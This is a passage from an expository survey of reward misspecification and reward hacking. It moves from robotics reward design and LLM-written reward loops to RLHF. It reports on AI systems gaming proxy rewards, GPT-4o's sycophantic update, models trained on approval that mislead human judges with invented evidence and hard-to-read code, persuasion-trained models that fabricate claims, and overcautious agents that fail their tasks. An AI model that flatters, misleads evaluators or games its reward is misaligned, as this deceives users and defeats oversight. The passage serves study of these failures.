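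Later work mostly confirms that over-optimisation happens, but not that it always follows a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it even in methods that fit no separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula described the results well. In tests of best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases where the true reward fell from the start, and others where it stayed level or fell, then suddenly rose at high n. A designer who stops at the first fall could therefore stop too early, although the reward may not recover.

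Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move given the amount of data. They model training as a choice among many answers whose true rewards are normally distributed, with M comparisons as the only information. If K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Moving further than about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41 percent. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The upper limit holds however the designer fits the reward, but it assumes that the pairs were chosen without knowledge of the answers'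 rewards.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward reflected no gain in true quality. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, but the models' behaviour changed a great deal. One proxy favoured confident details, and in 97 to 100 percent of tests, models trained on it invented facts about things that do not exist. The other favoured a show of diligence, and models trained on it dodged 67 to 98 percent of factual questions. A stable score is evidently not enough to show that a policy is behaving well.

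Inspection is still worth doing. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to evaluate reward models, in which accuracy on human preferences best predicted how training turned out. But accuracy can still be a poor predictor. The robots described earlier learned to spin or wave their arms from reward models with accuracies above 90 percent.

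### A reward for the wrong world

A reward can also fail because the designer is mistaken about the world the agent acts in, even if it would be exactly right in the world the designer pictures. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) illustrates this with three states. An agent starts in front of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer wants the safe state but has confused the switches, and so rewards pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state.

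More training only makes the agent more reliable at pressing the wrong switch. Asking the designer to compare rewards would not help either, because the designer would reject a reward for pressing the correct switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no reward that the designer would accept and that works in the real world. This seems to be true only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would satisfy the designer and work whichever way the switches were wired, which is another reason to reward results rather than actions. It would require a sensor that can tell the two end states apart.

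Their solution is to treat the reward as evidence of what the designer expects. An expectation might be that the agent visits a certain state or never enters another. A reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world breaks an expectation. Their method assumes that the program knows the designer's picture of the world, and works as follows:

1. The program finds every policy that would be optimal for the given reward if the designer's picture were correct.
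2. States that none of these policies visits might be forbidden. States that all of them visit might be goals.
3. The program looks for a policy that, in the real world, avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals.
4. If there isn't one, it asks the designer about the states that are in the way ("do I need to avoid this?") and tries again.

A designer who believes that a robot can't climb onto a table will not penalise it for doing so. Under the designer's beliefs, no optimal policy puts the robot on the table, so the program treats the table as possibly forbidden and asks before using it.

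Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world, including mazes and rooms with obstacles, in which the simulated designer was wrong about a path, a door or the position of a hazard. On average, the program took less than four minutes and needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions, with the most in grids of 121 squares. An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the given reward as a clue to a single true reward. A simplified version of it broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

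The new method broke no expectations, but it is designed to either find a policy that meets them all or report that it can't. The comparison with inverse reward design is also uneven because that method cannot ask questions. A program with access to the truth answered the new method's questions, whereas a real designer who has confused two switches may also be confused about them. The strongest assumption is that the program already has a description of what the designer believes about the world. A designer could write down a mistaken belief about a door in a small grid, but most people could not list everything they assume about a road.

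## Training on a doubtful reward and revising it

A designer who still doubts a reward after checking it can train the agent to avoid behaviour the reward may score wrongly. Or the designer can train as usual, watch what the agent does and change the reward. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used the second approach.

### The written reward as evidence

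People who write a reward usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations, and as very weak evidence about any others. In its example, a robot has to cross a grid quickly to reach a target while staying off the grass and out of the lava. The designer tests the reward on a map with grass and dirt but no lava, so the test can't show whether the reward would keep the robot out of lava.

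The method assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it. Write v for the proxy the designer chose, w for a possible true reward, and J_w(v) for the true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour that v produces. Then

P(v | w) = exp(β J_w(v)) / Z(w),

where β represents how carefully the designer chooses. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β J_w(u)) over every reward u that the designer could have written instead. Bayes' rule turns this around:

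P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w).

In an invented example, the training map offers a short route across four squares of grass and a detour that lowers the return by 2 because it takes longer. The designer's reward makes the robot take the detour, and the only alternative reward would have sent it across the grass. If each square of grass really lowers the return by 2, the detour has a true return of −2 and the short route −8. With β at 1, the designer would pick the detour reward more than 99 percent of the time. If grass is harmless, the short route has a true return of 0, and the designer would pick the detour reward only 12 percent of the time. If a program started with even odds, the designer's choice would raise its probability that grass is bad to 89 percent.

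Lava is different because the training map has none. Its value can't affect behaviour there under either reward, so the odds of each possible value don't change. If lava could be worth 5, 0 or −10 a square beforehand, it still could be afterwards.

The robot then makes plans that avoid whatever remains uncertain. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot can maximise the worst-case reward of each state or each trajectory, or compare each state's reward with that of a reference point. A robot that plans for the worst case will walk up to nine extra squares, at a penalty of 1 each, to avoid one square of lava.

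*Inverse Reward Design* tested this in four versions of the lava world. In two of them, the robot had a separate input for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the other two, the designer provided no lava indicator and the robot had to work from raw observations, but it still avoided the lava.

Z(w) takes the most computation, because each term in the sum requires a policy trained on a different reward. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion rewards, so a program can only use a sample of them. The program must also be given the training environment and the set of rewards the designer was choosing among.

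The method assumes that designers chose a reward that gives good results in the environment where they tried it, which also limits its use. It helps with things that were missing from that environment, but the boat in CoastRunners went wrong in the environment its designers had chosen. A program making this assumption would conclude that the designers probably wanted the boat to go in circles.

### Planning for the worst possible reward

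Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, do without probabilities. They start from an expert's behaviour and keep every reward under which the expert comes within ε of the best possible return. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst of these rewards:

max over π of min over w of J_w(π).

Their example has two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε at 25, both rewards fit the expert's choice, because even under the second reward the top route is only 20 worse than the bottom one. The method therefore picks the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. A program that had to match the expert under every reward would pick the top route.

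Huang and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time, but their exact algorithm is slow in practice. A faster version is a repeated game between the agent and an imaginary opponent. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of the rewards the opponent has chosen so far, and the opponent chooses the reward that is worst for the agent's policies so far. Both add random noise. The final policy picks at random among the policies from all the rounds. Its shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. On a desktop computer, a grid of 2,500 squares with 25 features took 325 rounds, or about 55 minutes.

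They demonstrated the task on a small grid with four kinds of terrain, then tested the agent on a larger grid with a fifth. The agent avoided the fifth kind completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. When each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction, the agent kept further away from the unknown terrain but sometimes landed on it.

Someone still has to set a limit on how bad the unknown could be. The method limits every weight to between −1 and 1, and without some limit the worst case would be infinitely bad. The comparison with inverse reward design also depends on how that method plans. Huang and colleagues argue that taking the worst case separately at each step may be too pessimistic. If either red or blue terrain carries a penalty of 10, but not both, a route that crosses one square of each has a total penalty of 10, while the step-by-step worst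 case gives 20.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy, such as ordinary human driving, can limit how far training moves away from it. The method in *Correlated Proxies* measures the distance by how the two policies spend their time. Write μ for the share of time the new policy spends on a given combination of situation and action, and μ₀ for the trusted policy's share. The distance is

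χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀,

so it grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the trusted policy rarely does.

If the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The reasoning is short. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a policy at distance χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. Training therefore subtracts a penalty of λ√χ² from the proxy return. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives λ as the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation means a stronger pull back to the trusted policy.

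Suppose r is 0.8. If training has raised the proxy by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If more training raises the proxy gain to 1.7 but χ² to 9, the bound falls to about −0.1. The true reward may still be higher than it was before training, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

The more usual approach compares the actions the two policies choose in each situation, which can miss large differences in where they spend their time. Suppose a car makes one unusual turn halfway through a trip of 1,000 steps and then drives normally, but along the pavement. Only one action in 1,000 differs from what the trusted driver would have done in the same place, yet the car spends half its time where that driver never goes. In experiments on several environments from Pan and colleagues, limiting the difference in time spent in each situation always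 led to a higher true reward than limiting the difference in actions. With limits on actions, it was sometimes hard to find a setting that prevented reward hacking and still left room for improvement.

### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues' result about thick-tailed errors, described earlier, is an objection to limits of this kind. Suppose a trusted driver takes a short cut along the pavement once in a million trips, and the reward overrates this by 10,000. A new policy that does it on 1 percent of trips gains 100 in average proxy reward. The KL divergence between the two policies' trips is only about 0.08, so a penalty based on it would do little to offset that gain.

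The same change gives a χ² of about 100, so a limit on χ² is much better at preventing it. But the designer has to know r to set the penalty, and rare errors make r very hard to estimate. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The short cut lowers r from 0.89 to about 0.1, which raises the right λ from 0.5 to 10. Even if people judge the true reward of 10,000 trips, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them includes the short cut, and the designer would then make the penalty 20 times too weak.

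### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has the agent mark down any action whose value is in dispute. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and also uses ratings from several annotators. It chooses the action with the highest

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average of the estimates, σ_m is the spread of the estimates and σ_h is the spread of the ratings. In the main experiments λ was 2 and α and β were both ½, so the divisor was 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action worth 8 with both spreads at 1 scores 2.7, which is less than the 3.3 for an action worth 4 with both spreads at 0.1.

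When an action's value is negative, the formula raises its score for uncertainty instead of lowering it. An action worth −10 with both spreads at 1 scores −3.3, while one worth −5 with both at 0.1 scores −4.2, so the agent would choose the first, which is both worse and less certain. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. If a car faces a large crash penalty, all its available actions could easily have negative values.

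The main test was a small grid containing a goal with a reward of 10 and a trap with a reward of 4 that was bad under the true objective. An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the cautious agent almost never did. Measuring the uncertainty without acting on it barely helped, leaving 13.5 visits per episode. Discounting the reward by the agent's own estimates alone reduced visits to 4, and discounting it by the annotators' ratings alone reduced them to 9.

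This is weak evidence for the method. The annotators were programs, and one gave ratings five times as noisy at the trap as elsewhere, so their disagreement largely showed the agent where the trap was. It's also unclear whether the agent did its task. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and an episode lasted at most 40 steps, so an agent that never reached the goal would have a return of −4.0, which is the average true return that Singha reports. But the average observed return of 9.1 suggests that the agent did reach the goal, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. On the largest grid, the average reward was 1.23, far below what an agent would get by regularly reaching a goal worth 10.

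### When caution makes an agent useless

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can work only if it can do its job in familiar conditions. Huang and colleagues ensured this by selecting maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every reward that fitted the expert's behaviour. On a real road, most trips include something new, such as a temporary sign or a lorry with an odd load. If every route has an unacceptable worst case, a car that plans for the worst case will not make the trip.

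Stopping is not always safe, either. A delivery robot can usually wait on the pavement for help, but a car that stops in a motorway lane because the road surface looks strange creates a new danger. Cautious training needs a fallback the designer knows is acceptable, and that fallback may differ between situations.

Limiting how far an agent can depart from a trusted policy makes it less useful in a different way. If the trusted policy never takes an action, μ₀ is zero for that action and χ² is infinite for any policy that takes it, however good the action is. An agent limited to human driving, for example, can drive more consistently than a human but can't adopt a manoeuvre that no human driver uses. Singha reports that, with discounting, penalty strengths (λ) above 10 made the agent reluctant to explore, so it could fail to reach the goal efficiently.

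More evidence can often solve the problem. Huang and colleagues showed this with a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track, with a blue block on one side and a yellow block on the other. The agent had no information about what happened at either block. After learning from an expert who avoided the blue block, it stayed in a narrow range between the two. When the researchers added a second expert, who was willing to pass the yellow block, the agent used that side of the track as well. An agent's excessive caution can therefore help researchers choose which demonstration to collect next.

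Penalising disagreement, as Singha's method does, doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake. The judges who couldn't see how hard the robot gripped all agreed that a forceful success looked fine, so a method like Singha's would have had no disagreement to penalise.

### Revising a reward after watching the agent

Most designers respond to bad behaviour by changing the reward and training again. Muslimani and colleagues warn that this can lead to reward overfitting, which means unintentionally fitting the reward to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment. Booth and colleagues studied the practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle names two problems with it, overfitting and invalid task specifications. In their study, practitioners struggled to design a good reward even for Hungry-Thirsty, a tiny grid world with food and water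 that Muslimani and colleagues later used to test their coefficient.

A simplified version shows how overfitting happens. Suppose the designer wants the agent to stay fed and gives it a reward of 1 for each step when it isn't hungry. To encourage drinking, the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for each step spent beside the water. A hungry agent at the water can stay there, or walk for three steps without reward and then earn 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ, staying is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth γ³/(1 − γ). Leaving is therefore better only if γ³ is more than 0.5, or γ is above about 0.79.

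A designer who tests this reward with γ at 0.9 will see the agent go to the food and will probably consider the reward finished, but someone who reuses it with γ at 0.75 will get an agent that never leaves the water. The reward's success depends on γ, which is not part of the reward. Changing the learning algorithm, the length of training or the size of the map could expose the same weakness.

Trying more rewards raises the chance of accepting a bad one. Suppose a bad reward produces good-looking behaviour in 10 percent of training runs. If a designer tries 20 bad rewards and stops at the first good-looking result, the chance of accepting one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Training the accepted reward again with a different random seed would catch most of these cases, but it requires another round of training.

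Designers sometimes need to revise a reward, because nobody can foresee every loophole and a circling boat is valuable evidence of one. Knox and colleagues' distinction between a true reward and its shaping suggests two kinds of revision that are easy to defend. The first corrects the true reward because the agent's behaviour has revealed a result that people care about but the reward doesn't measure, or measures wrongly. The designer should be able to justify this change to someone who has never seen the agent. The second changes only the shaping, to speed up learning, and the designer still judges the finished agent by the unchanged true reward. The hardest revision to defend is adjusting the weight of a real outcome, such as a crash, until the agent behaves, because the weight then no longer reflects how bad the designer thinks a crash is.

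### Language models that write rewards

Since about 2023, researchers have handed much of this trial and error to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, at the University of Edinburgh and at Anthropic, describes the loop that nearly all these systems share:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
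2. The system discards programs that don't run. Some systems also reject rewards that look wrong.
3. It trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. It evaluates the policies, either with the benchmark's own score or by having a model that can interpret images rate pictures of the behaviour.
5. It keeps the best reward or rewards, and the language model revises them in the light of the results.

The best-known example is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024. In one run, the language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 percent. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the language model how the value of each of its terms had changed during training. The model then wrote a new version.

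Later systems change parts of the loop. CARD stores earlier trajectories and trains on a new reward only if that reward ranks the successful trajectories above the failed ones. The original version of REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and has people compare videos of the resulting behaviour. DrEureka, which prepares robots for the real world, also tells the language model that motion should be stable and smooth.

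*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs these systems under the same conditions. The researchers compared six published systems on 21 simulated robotics tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve did best overall, but the others performed about equally well. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, and all four were simple. One was to keep the version of the policy that had scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version. Combining a few simple choices produced two new systems that outperformed the six.

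Revising the rewards seems to help only on some tasks. The researchers gave Eureka 16 rewards to try on each of ten tasks, either all at once or over several rounds with feedback. The choice made no difference on seven tasks, but more rounds helped on three harder ones. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

The researchers also used the EPIC distance described earlier to measure how far each system's best reward was from the benchmark's own. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not lead to better scores. The search found rewards that train well without getting closer to the benchmark's reward. That would matter more if the benchmark's reward were reliable.

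### High scores for the wrong behaviour

To find out what the scores meant, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot had done the task. For most clips, they also rated whether it had done it in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. The table gives the correlation between their ratings of success and the benchmark's score:

| Tasks | Correlation with score |
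|---|---|
| Simple manipulation with a robot arm | 0.78 |
| Movement of simple simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.36 |
| Walking and crawling with a humanoid robot | 0.26 |

On the humanoid tasks, 9 of the 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots mostly flailed their way forward. Because training might have stumbled on strange solutions, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so a robot can evidently earn the benchmark's reward for walking without walking.

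Flailing is not necessarily dangerous, but a robot that had to scratch a simulated patient's itch did something more worrying. It scored well on the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they didn't prevent this. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the same benchmark that represents patients' preferences, so a designer who had looked at both scores would have had a warning.

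Watching the videos would not have been a reliable check. On the assistive tasks, raters gave an average success rating of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average score was 0.24. Their ratings were too high because the arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether it touched the right place. A judge that sees only pictures has the same problem, and the loop then selects rewards whose policies look successful. The automated judge, Claude Opus 5, was off by about 0.42 on average when rating high-scoring policies, which a designer would be most likely to use. That was nearly twice its average error on the other policies.

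The researchers also found some clips where the camera angle completely hid the outcome. The model had rated them anyway, and people noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips. In an automated loop, those faulty ratings would have influenced which reward was kept.

The human evidence is limited. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. They didn't know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They agreed well on success (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on naturalness (0.54). All the tasks were simulated robotics, and one language model wrote all the rewards. The scratching robot is a single example, so it can't show how often rewards written this way lead to injury. The hand-written walking policies are stronger evidence, because one robot that earns a high reward while hopping backwards is enough to prove that the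 reward fails to rule out unwanted behaviour.

The researchers suspect that better reward-writing systems will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible because the loop in effect optimises twice. Training optimises the policy to exploit the reward, and the search optimises the reward so that the resulting policy gets a high evaluation. An error in the evaluation can therefore shape the result even if no individual reward contains it.

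### Signs that a revision fixed only the symptom

The car described earlier circled a roundabout because moving away from its destination was not penalised. Suppose each extra lap earns 20 points, and the designer adds a penalty of 100 points for a third extra lap. The car no longer keeps circling, but it makes two extra laps at every roundabout because they still earn 40 points. On a busy road, this might look like hesitation.

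The revision has moved the loophole instead of closing it, and repeating the loophole check on a recorded trip would have revealed this without any more training. The designer could close the loophole by making the car lose as much reward for each metre it moves away as it gains for each metre closer, so that a full lap earns no net reward. A revision is suspect if it targets a particular bad behaviour, such as a third lap, without changing why that behaviour was rewarded.

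A repair is also suspect if it works only under the conditions in which the designer made it. The revised reward should still produce good behaviour with a different discount factor, a larger network or longer training, and in situations not used in the revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a check of this kind. The researchers had developed their new systems on a few of the benchmark's tasks, so they recalculated the rankings without those tasks, and the new systems still came first and second. The check could not reveal a fault shared by all the benchmark's scores.

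Passing an easy test is not much reassurance either. During development, the same researchers added a test that rejected any reward under which a random policy earned more than an expert. It rejected none of about 600 rewards, and they removed it. A designer can make a harder test from old failures by storing every bad trajectory from earlier versions and requiring each new reward to rank it below an acceptable one, much as CARD does with successes and failures.

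Finally, the designer should keep at least one measurement that is not used to revise the reward. If the videos of the scratching robot improve after a change but the force on the patient's arm stays at 3 kilonewtons, the change has improved only what the judge can see. Once someone adjusts the reward to reduce the force, the force reading no longer works as this check, and the designer needs another measurement.

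## Language models trained on human approval

No sensor can measure whether a chatbot's answer helped or harmed someone. Companies therefore began by asking people to compare two answers to the same prompt, much as Christiano and colleagues had asked people to compare two clips of robots. The rest of the procedure is also much the same. For language models, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

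### Leaving "harmless" to the raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic mostly let paid raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, raters compared two answers to a prompt and picked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. When judging harmlessness, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. A model trained on both sets of judgements was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone, so people can evidently teach a model something about harm without defining it.

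Human approval may be a less stable training signal than it looks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority judgment of harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions, whereas random noise would mostly cancel out. Removing those raters isn't obviously right, though, since someone may be inconsistent because the case is hard.

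In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts, and the experimenter then secretly swapped some of their recorded choices. The participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. This doesn't prove that their original choices were arbitrary, because people can choose for good reasons and then forget what they chose. A second result is more worrying for a designer. When Wu corrupted the labels used to fit reward models, the reward signal was fairly robust, halving only once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. But the models' accuracy on pairs of answers hardly changed, so the usual check would have missed the damage.

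### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers.

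OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

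A small change in weighting can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frank answer scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the frank answer wins by 5.8 to 5.6. At 70 percent, the flattering answer wins by 5.9 to 5.7, although neither signal has changed and each still looks reasonable.

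The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
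| A/B tests with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before, but it wasn't on the list of things testers checked, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good metrics. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

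The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used to train the update. A model that had learned to earn good ratings would be expected to do well on the test. The testers' unease was the only result that suggested a problem.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night to limit the damage, then restored the earlier model over about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

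The explanation is only OpenAI's early assessment. The company hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, or any figures for how many people the model harmed. But nobody disputes that a model can pass these checks and still behave in a way its developer rejects within days.

### From a slight bias to a habit

Even if raters only slightly prefer flattery, training can produce a lot of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data skews the reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour.

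The formulas given earlier show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model. Suppose a user states something false, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer gets a reward higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model initially gives each answer half the time and is trained in the same way as the text generator with three outputs, it will agree 88 percent of the time with λ at 0.1 and 98 percent with λ at 0.05.

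### Wrong answers that convince people

People can recognise flattery if they look for it, but training on approval may also make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks: answering a question about a long story and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes to judge a program.

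The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
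| Reading, reward from general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent. The evaluator still found no fault with the trained model's program, because it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

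People tried at least as hard with answers from the models trained on human approval, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws did little better than chance on the approval-trained models.

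### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the program cut them off after a few hundred. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the main way left to get reward was to sound convincing.

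Chandna and colleagues gave both the full story, used a newer language model and made a few other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect evidently depends on details of the setup.

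The original paper's first author replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the programming problems were too long for the model's input, and that a strict limit on the length of its programs might have encouraged dense code. But they reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

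The criticism seems right about what the experiment shows. The people in the study had the story and the trained model still fooled them, so the experiment is good evidence that optimising for a bad judge's approval can produce answers that mislead better judges. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the reward model the information it needs. The experiment is more like the case of the robot whose judges couldn't see how hard it gripped. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products that trained on users' feedback.

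### Asking people later

One response is to ask people for their judgement after they have seen the consequences of the advice. *RLHS* (2025) simulates those consequences during training, then tests the result with people in a marketplace setting. Users initially gave the ordinary RLHF model an average satisfaction score of 3.74, marginally higher than the model trained with hindsight. Once they learned how things had turned out, their satisfaction with the RLHF model fell significantly, and the hindsight-trained model scored significantly higher, at 3.71.

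This supports OpenAI's decision to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a purchase is an easy case because the buyer soon finds out whether the product was good. Someone who receives bad advice about a career or an illness may not find out it was bad for years, and a simulator would have to predict correctly what happens in those years.

Rewarding a model for changing somebody's mind is worse than rewarding it for pleasing them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. In one setting, a model trained against a stubborn listener went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. It used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73 percent of games when trained against a neutral listener. The listener's resistance made the model less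 honest, which suggests that sceptical judges may not solve the problem.

### Bringing written rules back

Developers responded to the weaknesses of raters partly by writing down what they wanted. These texts take several forms, and it matters who interprets them during training.

*Constitutional AI* uses a short list of principles, called a constitution, to train a model to be harmless. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but a language model judged harmlessness. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle from the list. It then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from its choices. The paper reports that the resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and about as helpful. A designer can also read the principles, unlike the unstated criteria of thousands of raters.

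The model that applies the principles still has plenty of discretion. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for an automated judge of harm to consider whether an answer is offensive, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice without care, but also to "use your overall judgement", which is roughly what Anthropic had asked of its raters. Automated judges also have their own instabilities. Wu tested 15 language models with swapped preferences and found that they detected the swaps mainly by matching text. When they could not refer to their earlier reasoning, some missed more than half of the swaps, and under explicit social pressure nearly all accepted them.

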